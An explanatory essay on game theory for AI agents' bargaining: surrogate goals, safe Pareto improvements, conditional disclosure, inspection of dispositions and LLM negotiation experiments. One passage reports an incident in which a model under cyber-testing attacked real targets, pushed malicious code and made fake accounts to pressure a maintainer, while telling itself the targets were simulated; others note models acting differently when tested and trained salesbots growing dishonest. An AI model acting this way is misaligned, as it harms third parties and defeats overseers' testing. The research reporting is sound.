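The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because a model that detected no surrogate threat answered the question as it normally would. The method had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of them, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. The three-step method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the team had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

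These models were already old when the results came out in April 2026, so newer ones might follow even a simple prompt more reliably. The experiments also had no threatener that could choose what to threaten, so they tested whether an agent can keep its side of the arrangement, but not whether anyone would threaten the surrogate goal instead of the real one.

### Making conflict cheaper

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Another kind replaces a war with a lottery. Suppose two countries are about to fight over territory worth 10. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and fighting would cost each country 2. On average, the first would gain 4 from the war and the second would gain 2. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, they would gain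 6 and 4 on average. They don't have to agree on a fair division, and the stronger country keeps its advantage.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when self-interested agents would choose such arrangements. In the paper's model, players submit programs that can renegotiate. Each program works out the outcome if both sides kept to their original demands. If that outcome would be wasteful, the program proposes one that is better for both sides, which takes effect if the other program proposes the same one. Otherwise, the program acts on its original demand.

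In their example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for their employers to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. By renegotiating, the assistants can at least agree on the third slot.

Agents might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solved this problem by proving that, under certain conditions, agents will prefer programs that together guarantee each side a minimum payoff. That minimum is the worst that side could get from any outcome that wastes nothing, which is 1 for each employer. An agent can safely offer this fallback because the other side would get at least as much by conceding completely, and so has no reason to hold out for it.

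The proof assumes that agents choose their programs independently, can read each other's programs exactly and know what every outcome is worth to everyone. It also assumes they believe that nobody will bargain harder against them because they are willing to renegotiate. That belief seems reasonable if other agents respond to the details of a program. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that they might respond to something cruder, such as whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and make tougher demands of any agent that does.

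Agents might also raise their original demands because they expect to lose little from conflict. For example, an agent that would demand 50 per cent of a pie if it knew renegotiation was impossible might instead demand 60 per cent from everyone, including those who refuse to renegotiate. Others may then refuse to take part because the arrangement has made the agent more aggressive. Insurers face a similar problem, called moral hazard, when insured people take more risks.

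The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not certain enough to rely on it. Its 2026 agenda describes two ways early decisions could prevent this. One is that agents might lose the incentive to adopt them, for example by making demands before they adopt a surrogate goal. They would then have nothing at stake in the surrogate threats their demands will provoke, so others may suspect them of asking for too much.

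Agents might also lose the ability to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose a developer forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt such a goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing a narrow exception. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort.

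### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

Some conflicts happen because one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and war would cost each of them 1. The second country wins 70 per cent of the time if it is strong and 20 per cent if it is weak, so it can expect 6 from fighting if strong and 1 if weak. The first country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the second is strong. Offering 6 would always keep the peace and leave the first country with 4. Offering 1 leaves it with 9 if the second country is weak and an expected 2 from war if the second is strong, for an average of 7.6. The first country therefore offers 1, and a strong opponent fights because it expects more from war.

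A strong country could avoid this war by letting inspectors in. But in an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack by surprise, so the strong country keeps them out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. The second country's program reveals its secrets only to a program that will accept the agreed division and won't exploit what it learns. It reveals nothing to any other program and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for players with secrets, much like Tennenholtz's for program games, so such programs can support outcomes that waste nothing.

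Conditional disclosure can therefore prevent conflicts in which agents could prove their strength but don't dare to. It could also prevent sales from falling through because the buyer and seller each hide what the item is worth to them. But it doesn't determine how the agents should divide the gains. Once the first country knows that its opponent is strong, any division that gives the opponent between 6 and 8 is at least as good for both as war, and they may still fight over which to choose.

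No AI system or human institution can yet make such commitments reliably. An agent would have to prove that the code it shares is the code it runs, and sharing the code might reveal the agent's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they could inspect each other and report only what they had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

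### Less damage or less reward?

Visible refusal reduces what a threatener can earn. Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements mostly leave those earnings alone, because threateners would otherwise have no reason to accept them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they have agreed in advance what to do for each combination. One driver also has the option of conceding, which gives the other 8 and itself 0. It would never normally choose this, but the total of 8 is more than they can get in any other way, and they can share it through side payments:

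| | Ordinary Chicken | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so it halves both the gain from daring against a driver who swerves and the loss from daring against one who doesn't. Under selection, the population settles with one driver in six daring, with or without the agreement, though the agreement raises the average payoff from about 2.67 to 3.83.

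Side payments also give the drivers something else to disagree about. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements possible much more often but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

A fallback can even remove a loss that limits the spread of threateners. If both sides in the demand for 4 submit renegotiating programs, the guaranteed minimum is 6 for the target and 0 for the threatener. Suppose they get exactly this when the target refuses. The threatener then loses nothing from a failed threat, instead of 1, so threats never lose money and the 0.8 threshold disappears. But a refuser now gets 6 against a fixed threatener, the same as a payer, and still keeps 10 against a threatener that reads and avoids it. Refusal can then spread even if most threateners are fixed. Once nearly everyone refuses, threats earn almost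 nothing, but selection no longer removes the agents that make them, and targets still lose 4 from each threat.

Surrogate goals leave the threatener's loss at 1, so the threshold remains. They also mean that refusal no longer harms the target's original interests, which are what selection acts on. A target that gradually stopped caring whether anyone burned money would therefore keep its 10 more often and outperform targets that still cared. Threateners who could detect this change would go back to ordinary threats. Otherwise, they would burn more money and collect less, so the surrogate goal would reduce their earnings only because targets had secretly stopped honouring it.

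## Can inspection tell a real disposition from a display?

A target that has secretly stopped caring about its surrogate goal looks the same from the outside as one that still cares. Any disposition that changes how others behave can be worth faking. A threatener can bluff, and a cheat can pass for a cooperator until someone trusts it.

### What must each side prove?

A threat seems easier to prove than kindness. The threatener only has to show that it will do the damage in one situation, when the target refuses. An agent that wants general trust has to show that it won't harm others in any situation, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose it behaves badly in one situation in 1,000. An inspector who tries 100 situations at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and would need to try about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault.

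But this compares a narrow threat with a very broad kind of kindness. A farmer who promises to return a neighbour's help with the harvest also has to prove only one conditional act, which is all the neighbour needs to know. Ruthlessness can be broad too. A single concession disproves an agent's claim that it never yields to anyone.

Even a single threat includes a promise to leave the target alone if it pays, and that promise needs proof too. A target that pays 4 twice ends up with 2, the same as if it had refused at the start.

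The threatener must also prove that nothing will undo its commitment. Suppose the target refuses to pay 4 but offers 1 to call the threat off. If the threatener accepts, the target ends up with 9 and the threatener with 1, instead of the 2 and −1 they would get if the threat were carried out. A target that expects the threatener to accept will never pay 4. The threatener therefore has to show that it would turn down an offer it would be better off taking, and that no owner, ally or court could stop it from carrying out the threat.

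Promises are harder to bargain away. If returning the help costs the farmer 1 and is worth 3 to his neighbour, the farmer would pay at most 1 to get out of his promise, and the neighbour would want at least 3 to release him. The neighbour will also complain if the farmer breaks his word, whereas no target complains that a threatener failed to carry out a threat. (The farmer can still slip away to Florida, so his promise needs some proof too.)

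Ruthlessness is therefore easier to verify than kindness only when the kindness has to hold in every situation. That case still matters because people who give an AI system wide access to their affairs rely on it to behave well in situations they haven't foreseen.

### Can a little noise destroy a commitment?

One might expect nearly perfect inspection to work nearly as well as perfect inspection. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that it may not work at all. His example was a firm that commits to a large output before its rival decides how much to produce. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, use this version, with the leader's payoff first:

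| | Rival holds back | Rival produces normally |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses a large output | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader chooses a normal output | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A normal output is better for the leader whatever the rival does. If neither firm could see the other's choice, both would produce normally and get 1. But a rival that sees a large output holds back, so a leader whose choice is visible can get 2.

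Now suppose the rival misreads the leader's choice 1 per cent of the time. If the rival is certain that the leader has chosen a large output, it will treat any sign of a normal output as a misreading and hold back anyway. The leader could then switch to a normal output and get 3, so the rival can't be certain of a large output. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, both produce normally, as they would if the rival saw nothing.

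In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the firms randomise. In one of them, the leader chooses the large output 99 per cent of the time. When the rival sees a normal output, that output is equally likely to be normal or a misread large one, so the rival can't dismiss what it sees. It always holds back after seeing a large output, and does so about 49 per cent of the time after seeing a normal one. The leader averages 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Even if the rival misreads one choice in ten, the leader averages about 1.88.

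In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) calculated that this kind of equilibrium exists in Bagwell's own example as long as the signal is right at least 75 per cent of the time. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the reply to games with many players and almost any payoffs. But in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, Bhaskar (2009) found that the reply fails when the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price.

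People seem to keep most of the advantage of committing first. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for money and draw numbered chips to decide whether the second player received a false signal. With a 1 per cent chance of a false signal, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10 per cent chance, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a longer session 9 of 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds. The second players mostly acted as if the signal was true. They received a signal of commitment and acted as though the leader hadn't committed only 16 times out of 212.

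Commitment does less well under selection. Oechssler and Schlag found that with any noise at all, the replicator dynamics can lead a population to the outcome without commitment, where it stays. The set of starting points that lead there does not vanish as the noise becomes very small. Under the same dynamics, populations near van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium circle it without settling. Only one of the processes Oechssler and Schlag studied reliably favours commitment when noise is slight, and it requires agents to know the exact mix of strategies on the other side.

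Bagwell's problem is more serious for promises than for threats. Someone who is certain a conditional promise is real will cooperate whatever the signal, so the promiser can gain by cheating. A target who is certain a threat is real will give in whatever the signal, but the threatener gains nothing by secretly remaining unbound, unless binding itself has drawbacks.

The second player may also have to give up some payoff to look. A second player who already knows what the first will have done has no reason to check, and a first player who expects no check has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small loss from looking makes the payoffs the same as if nobody could look. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. It can also return if the second player can choose how much payoff to give up for a more precise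 signal, as *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds for contests.

### When the ability to deceive evolves too

In these models, the chance of a misreading is fixed, but Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let selection change it. Each individual in their model has preferences, which may differ from its real interests, and a level of cunning, which takes resources to maintain. When two individuals meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. Otherwise, each sees the other's preferences.

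In almost all games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays efficiently, meaning in the way that gives the largest total payoff. Newcomers can invade a less efficient population by imitating the residents when they meet them and playing efficiently with one another. The Clan programs displaced the Dares and Readers in a similar way.

Efficient play also has to withstand deceivers. In games where residents can punish others by holding them below the efficient payoff, efficient play is stable if the gain from deviating is no larger than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of extra cunning divided by the chance that it works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used at the start, defecting against a cooperator gains 1. If cunning costs 0.3 and works half the time, its effective cost is 0.6, and deceivers spread because they gain 0.5 on average at a cost of 0.3. If cunning costs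 0.6 and still works half the time, its effective cost is 1.2, and cooperation is stable. Nobody in a stable population of this kind has extra cunning, because there is nothing to gain from it.

In the stable population that Heller and Mohlin construct, residents cooperate, and those that aren't fooled punish anyone who doesn't. When deception takes too little effort, no population is stable. They suggest that the population may then cycle endlessly, with naive cooperators giving way to a mixture of more and less cunning individuals and later returning.

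The result depends heavily on what individuals see when nobody is deceiving them. If each sees the other's preferences with any probability below 1 in that case, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer stable, however heavy the fitness burden of deception. And if individuals can have different preferences towards different types, exploitation can survive. In Hawk-Dove, Heller and Mohlin found stable populations in which each type cooperates only with its own kind and the more cunning types exploit the less cunning ones. The exploiters don't take over because the fitness burden of being cunning is as large as the benefit.

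Efficiency is also a weak protection against extortion, because it concerns only the total payoff. That total is 10 whether the target pays 4 or is never threatened, and it falls to 1 only if the extorter carries out the threat.

### Is the code on show the code that runs?

Program games assume that each player reads the program that will really act, but an AI system could show one program and run another. A digital signature can prove who vouched for a file, but not which file a machine is running. An inspector who examines the machine itself still learns nothing about copies running elsewhere, or about what the machine will run next week. Someone may also be able to override the program, for example a developer who can retrain it or switch it off. An agent has to rule all of this out before its threats or promises are fully believable.

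*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an agent might also make itself easy to read only after secretly changing something in its surroundings. An inspector could then read the whole program correctly and still miss the trap.

The same essay describes several devices that could make commitments believable. The simplest is an automatic mechanism that outsiders can easily understand, such as the nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built so that sensors alone could trigger them. Such mechanisms couldn't prove general goodwill, but they suit narrow promises as well as narrow threats. For example, a seller could back a promise to deliver just as simply, with a deposit that goes to the buyer if the goods don't arrive.

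Agents might instead build an arbitrator together, with far more computing power than any of them has, to check whether their commitments are sincere. Building it together would make it hard for any one agent to bias it, but running it might take more resources than the resulting agreements were worth. Using existing trust takes fewer resources. If A can read B because they share components, and B and C trust each other because of their history, B can vouch for A and C to each other.

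Both of these arrangements need support from agents that expect to benefit. Likely victims of extortion have no reason to help pay for an arbitrator that certifies threats. They could insist that it certify only promises, but they have no such veto over the automatic mechanism.

### Can anyone read a disposition from a model's weights?

A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Someone who has the weights has the whole mechanism, but can't simply read from them what the model would do in a given situation. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares this with research on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, where years of effort mostly failed to explain how just 302 neurons produce the worm's behaviour. The essay adds that being able to explain how a system reached one decision doesn't mean being able to predict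 what it will do when it bargains.

An inspector who has the weights can run the model in thousands of test situations, which helps find faults that appear once in 1,000. This doesn't help if the model can tell a test from real use, which is the case the theorem on undetectable deviations covers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, warned in 2025 work on sabotage testing that a sophisticated model might misbehave only when it was confident of success, and that AISI's own methods might not catch this.

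An inspector could also just ask the agent, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that the answers are a poor guide. AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real harm resulted.

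In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation and asked the model what the task allowed. The model frequently attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar but less marked problems. While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore mislead an inspector as much as asking it questions.

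The model may have answered sincerely, but for someone deciding whether to rely on it, a sincere answer that doesn't predict its conduct is no better than a lie. Better conduct can also be ambiguous. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised that someone was testing them.

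### Who gains when inspection is imperfect?

Suppose an inspector recognises a real threatener with probability *d* and mistakes a bluffer for a real one with probability *b*. The target pays only when the inspection convinces it that the threatener is real. A real threatener averages 5*d* − 1, as before. A bluffer gets 4 when it convinces the target and 0 when it doesn't, so it averages 4*b*. Real threateners do better than bluffers if *b* is below (5*d* − 1)/4.

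The same calculation works for promises in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. The first player cooperates only if convinced that the second will cooperate too. A real cooperator convinces the first player with probability *d*, and gets −1 if it does and −2 otherwise, for an average of −2 + *d*. A cheat convinces the first player with probability *b*, and gets 0 if it does and −2 otherwise, for an average of −2 + 2*b*. Real cooperators therefore do better than cheats only if *b* is below *d*/2.

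| How often the real type convinces others | Real threateners beat bluffers that convince less than | Real cooperators beat cheats that convince less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 45% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |

Once agents with the real disposition convince others more than a third of the time, fakes are a greater danger to cooperative dispositions than to ruthless ones. A real threatener loses out by being sincere only when its target isn't convinced, while a real cooperator loses out whenever others believe it, because it passes up the chance to cheat them.

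At some levels of accuracy, inspection therefore favours real threateners over bluffers but not real cooperators over cheats. If real types convince others 90 per cent of the time and fakes 60 per cent, real threateners average 3.5 and bluffers 2.4, while real cooperators average −1.1 and cheats −0.8. Real cooperators would do better than cheats if better detection meant that cheats convinced others less than 45 per cent of the time.

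The size of this range depends on the stakes. If the real threatener lost 20 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, it would average only 1.6 and the bluffer would do better. If cheating gained only 0.2 more than cooperating, instead of 1 more, real cooperators would beat any cheat that convinced others less than 75 per cent of the time. Imperfect inspection therefore favours real ruthlessness mainly when carrying out a threat loses the threatener little and cheating gains much more than cooperating.

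These averages assume that others keep trusting what they see, but they will stop if too many displays are false. In both games, believing a convincing display is worthwhile only if at least half of such displays are real. With the same 90 and 60 per cent, fewer than half of convincing promises are real once cheats make up more than 60 per cent of the population. The first player then defects against everyone, and both cheats and real cooperators get −2.

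If targets stop believing threats, bluffers get 0 and real threateners still get −1 from each threat. Selection then removes the real threateners, and they can't return until inspection improves enough for targets to believe them again. But real cooperators can wait out a period of distrust without doing worse than cheats, provided they don't have to move before they know what the other player has done.

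## Do trading partners avoid ruthless agents while owners choose them?

A buyer who distrusts a seller can often go to another shop. Most of the models so far leave this out, because they pair agents at random and make each one deal with whoever it meets. If agents can choose their partners, a visibly ruthless one may be able to deal only with other ruthless agents.

Many agents bargain on someone else's behalf. The owner, employer or electorate choosing a representative may want one for the same qualities that deter trading partners.

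### When everyone can change partners

In Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026), agents choose whom to play with. Each agent's type determines what it wants from an encounter, and in the basic version everyone can see everyone's type. A set of pairings is stable if no agent wants to depart from its agreement with its partner, and no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other. Partners may toss a coin to decide who takes which role. Selection depends on the agents' material payoffs, which may differ from what they want.

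One of the examples resembles Chicken. An obstinate agent always insists, so a selfish agent paired with it does best to yield, which gives the selfish agent 2 and the obstinate one 4. But two selfish agents can toss a coin to decide who yields, and average 3 each. Any two selfish agents with obstinate partners will therefore leave them and pair up. The obstinate agents are left with one another, and because both insist, each gets less than 2. The Dare programs could exploit Readers only because a Reader had to play whoever it met.

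Plain selfishness and plain benevolence also have weaknesses. In another of Wang and Wu's games, if one agent helps and its partner doesn't, the helper gets 2 and the partner gets 8. If neither helps, each gets 3. The largest total is 10, so partners do best by taking turns helping, which gives each an average of 5.

| Type | What it wants | What can happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | It never helps, so two of them get 3 each |
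| Efficient | The largest total for the pair | It may do all the helping and get 2 |
| Morally constrained selfish | Its own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as large as possible | It averages at least 5 |
| Parochial efficient | The largest total for the pair, but only with a partner of its own type | It averages 5 |

Wang and Wu proved that when types are visible, morally constrained selfish agents and parochial agents do at least as well as any single rival type, in every game of this kind and whatever the rival's share of the population. A morally constrained selfish agent that gets less than half the total can find another agent in the same position and split the total evenly with it. Being able to leave therefore protects it from unfair terms as well as from waste. A parochial agent may accept a bad deal from its own kind, but another parochial agent then gains what it loses.

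When types are hidden, only the parochial type is sure to keep its advantage. A morally constrained agent risks exploitation when it proposes a fair exchange to a stranger, so it may stay in a bad partnership. A parochial agent puts no value on dealing with outsiders, so it loses nothing by leaving them to look for its own kind. Partner choice in this model therefore favours agents that cooperate among themselves, like the Clan programs, rather than agents that are kind to everyone. Unlike the Clan programs, though, parochial agents leave outsiders alone instead of daring against them.

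The model assumes that changing partners takes no effort. If it does take effort, a visibly tough bargainer can demand more than a fair share, but the extra is limited to what its partner would lose by going elsewhere. Suppose bargainers are dividing 10, fair partners offer 5, and finding one uses up 2. The tough bargainer can then demand 7, because its partner would get only 3 by leaving. If finding a fair partner used up 4, the tough bargainer could demand 9.

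### When the victim cannot leave

Wang and Wu's agents can change partners but can't opt out of playing. (The results still hold if agents can opt out, provided that being alone is worse than the worst partnership.) The model therefore doesn't cover an extortionist, who can still harm people who refuse to deal with him.

Suppose the target in the running example can move out of reach. If moving uses up 3, the target would rather move than give up 4, so the threatener could demand at most 3. If the target can't move, the threatener could demand almost 8, the damage it threatens to do.

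Partner choice can even help ruthless players when they are the only ones who have it. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had 167 students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma over 60 rounds. In each group, one "double player" played separately against two others. Mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents. In 29 of the 46 groups, the double player could also replace one partner every ten rounds with a student who earned nothing while waiting.

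The experimenters called double players extortioners if they cooperated at least 10 per cent less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. Only one of the 17 double players who could not replace anyone met this description, compared with 13 of the 29 who could. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1 cents. In the other groups with replacement, both sides averaged 22.1 cents.

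The double players used their power to select for compliance. When a partner had cooperated half the time or less, they replaced that partner in 51 per cent of cases, compared with only 17 per cent for more cooperative partners. Players could see each other's moves but couldn't inspect each other's dispositions, and the double players kept their positions however they behaved. A slight majority of those with the power to replace partners didn't become extortioners.

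### Why an owner might send a ruthless agent

Economists call it strategic delegation when someone sends an agent whose aims differ from their own in order to change how the other side responds. Suppose an owner would be content with 5 out of 10 but instructs its agent to refuse anything below 7. The counterpart will ask for 5 unless it knows the agent will refuse. If it reads the instructions, it settles for 3 and the owner gets 7. Otherwise, the agent refuses its request for 5 and both sides get nothing.

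If the counterpart reads the instructions with probability *d*, the tough agent earns 7*d* on average. An agent that asks for 5 always earns 5, so toughness earns more only if *d* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The threatener in the running example needed a probability of only 20 per cent because it had no deal to lose. Here, the owner loses a guaranteed 5 whenever the counterpart doesn't read the instructions.

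As with any commitment, the counterpart must also believe that the owner won't change the instructions during the talks. If both owners send agents that insist on 7, neither gets anything.

An owner who followed this reasoning would choose a tough agent only if the other side was likely to see how tough it was. In experiments, though, people choose tough representatives even when the other side cannot read the representatives' instructions.

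### Voters who choose selfish representatives

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 630 students, based on climate negotiations. In the simplest version, six players had €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, half of its money, the players kept the rest. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest.

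In another version, 18 students formed six "countries" of three, and one representative from each country decided how much of the country's €120 to contribute. The computer picked the first representatives at random. Each group played the game three times, and the countries could replace their representatives after the first two games. There were 15 groups of each kind, and 15 more in which 18 students each played for themselves.

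After the first game, the representatives whom voters kept had contributed significantly less than those they removed. The same tendency appeared after the second game but was not statistically significant. By then, however, candidates who pledged to contribute less than others were winning more than their share of elections. Voters whose own pledges were selfish chose selfish candidates 71 per cent of the time, while those whose pledges were fair chose fair candidates 79 per cent. The representatives mostly kept their pledges.

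Selfish players, who gave less than half their money, earned more than fair ones because others often made up the difference. In one group of six, three selfish players gave €44 between them instead of their fair share of €60. The other three gave €76, so the group reached its target. The selfish players kept about €25 each and the others about €15. If the others had given only €20 each, the group would have missed the target, and each of them would have had a 10 per cent chance of keeping their remaining €20, worth €2 on average.

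Fair representatives learned to make up for selfish ones. They covered the whole shortfall in four of the 15 groups in the first game and in ten in the third. But groups with representatives earned less on average than groups of six who played for themselves, so each country's preference for a selfish representative was a kind of social dilemma.

Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they consistently gave less than others and got others to compensate. A player could meet this description without making a threat. Still, the players really did select their representatives, and their earnings depended on the choice, although there were only two elections. All 18 students saw every contribution, but only a candidate's own country saw the pledges. A representative's toughness therefore influenced other countries through the representative's record, not through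 instructions. The other countries couldn't form a new group without the selfish representatives, and refusing to compensate for them would have meant risking everything they had left.

### Rewards for beating the other side

Owners can also make an agent tougher by rewarding it for doing better than its counterpart. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested this with 102 students, who played 49 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in fixed pairs for the same payoffs of 30 and 10 cents. In 18 pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 per cent more than the other, and both knew which one. In another 18, either player could win the bonus. The remaining 15 pairs had no such bonus.

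| | No bonus | One player can win it | Either player can win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were cooperative | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average earnings per round, before the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

Of the 18 players who could win a bonus that their partners couldn't, ten won it. Their partners often defected in protest, but the players whom Becks and Milinski identified as extortioners didn't become more cooperative as the game went on. Excluding the bonus, these players earned less than the generous players in pairs where no bonus was offered. The bonus, which was about as large as an average player's total earnings from the 49 rounds, more than made up for this.

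Afterwards, the players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players in the pairs without a bonus received an average rating of 2.0, while extortioners who were the only one in their pair able to win the bonus received 5.1. The extortioners' partners would evidently have avoided them if the experiment had allowed players to leave.

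Announcing the bonus revealed one player's motive, but Becks and Milinski didn't compare this with a secret bonus, and the experiment involved no selection among players. They also identified extortioners partly by who had earned more, and accepted that the behaviour wasn't extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The experiment is better evidence that a reward for winning makes people persist in hard bargaining than that it makes them follow a particular strategy.

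### Warm and dominant AI agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test with AI agents, a competition in which 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for language-model agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of furniture. Each agent negotiated with every other agent, and no agent could see another's instructions.

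A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning a friendly and understanding manner, and for dominance, meaning firm pursuit of one's own interests. An agent could rate high on both. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points than cold agents when they reached one. Dominant agents reached deals less often but got better terms when they succeeded. Even counting the negotiations that failed, they claimed more in the price negotiations than less dominant agents.

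Openly ruthless instructions worked badly in the negotiations that MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to extract as much value as it could.

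An agent can therefore have a warm manner without a kind disposition. The owner of "Therapist 2.0" satisfied both its trading partners and themselves by sending an agent that was pleasant to deal with and intent on winning. The trading partners could respond to its friendliness but couldn't see the purpose behind it, which they would have learned if they had been able to read its instructions.

The competition involved only weak selection. Entrants revised their agents after a preliminary round, but successful agents didn't multiply. The prizes also depended partly on the impression an agent left on its counterparts, which favoured warmth more than profit alone would have. And because every agent had to negotiate with every other, an agent that walked away got no deal instead of a better partner.

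### When both sides know the settings

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, study a setting closer to delegation with visible instructions. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine language models. The prompts told both sides how patient each agent was, meaning how much less a deal would be worth to that agent after another round of talks. An owner can set its agent's patience without changing how much the owner actually loses from delay.

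Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of haggling shows why this matters. Two bargainers take turns to make offers, and each values a deal one round later at a fraction *δ* of the same deal now. If *δ*₁ belongs to the bargainer who makes the first offer and *δ*₂ to the other, the first offerer gets a share of

(1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂).

When both fractions are 0.9, the first offerer's share is about 53 per cent. If the first offerer's owner sets its patience to 0.95 and the other side knows it, the share rises to about 69 per cent. If the other owner then does the same, the share falls to about 51 per cent.

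Liang and Xu found that the announced patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. This figure measures the effect of changing an announced setting, not the effect of announcing it, and patience is a mild form of toughness. The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, but they took about three rounds on average, where theory predicts 1.25, so an owner that makes its agent very patient may face delays.

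When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got about 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The study did not include any selection among models, but its results would give firms a reason to choose models that bargain well in the role they need.

### Training an agent to make money

An owner can also train an agent on its profits, which is a form of selection even if the owner never asks for ruthlessness. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in simulated sales where the buyer and seller exchange offers and messages. Training made the model better at bargaining and less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, they became aggressive instead of reaching a fair compromise. Sellers came out ahead, and the total gains were smaller than before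 training.

The same team tested five untrained models, varying whether each side knew the other's limit, the worst price it would accept. Agents did worse when they knew the other side's limit. In bargaining between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer got 52 per cent of the gains when both sides knew both limits, and 70 per cent when only the seller did. Uninformed agents often opened with demands that the other side could not have accepted, while informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more.

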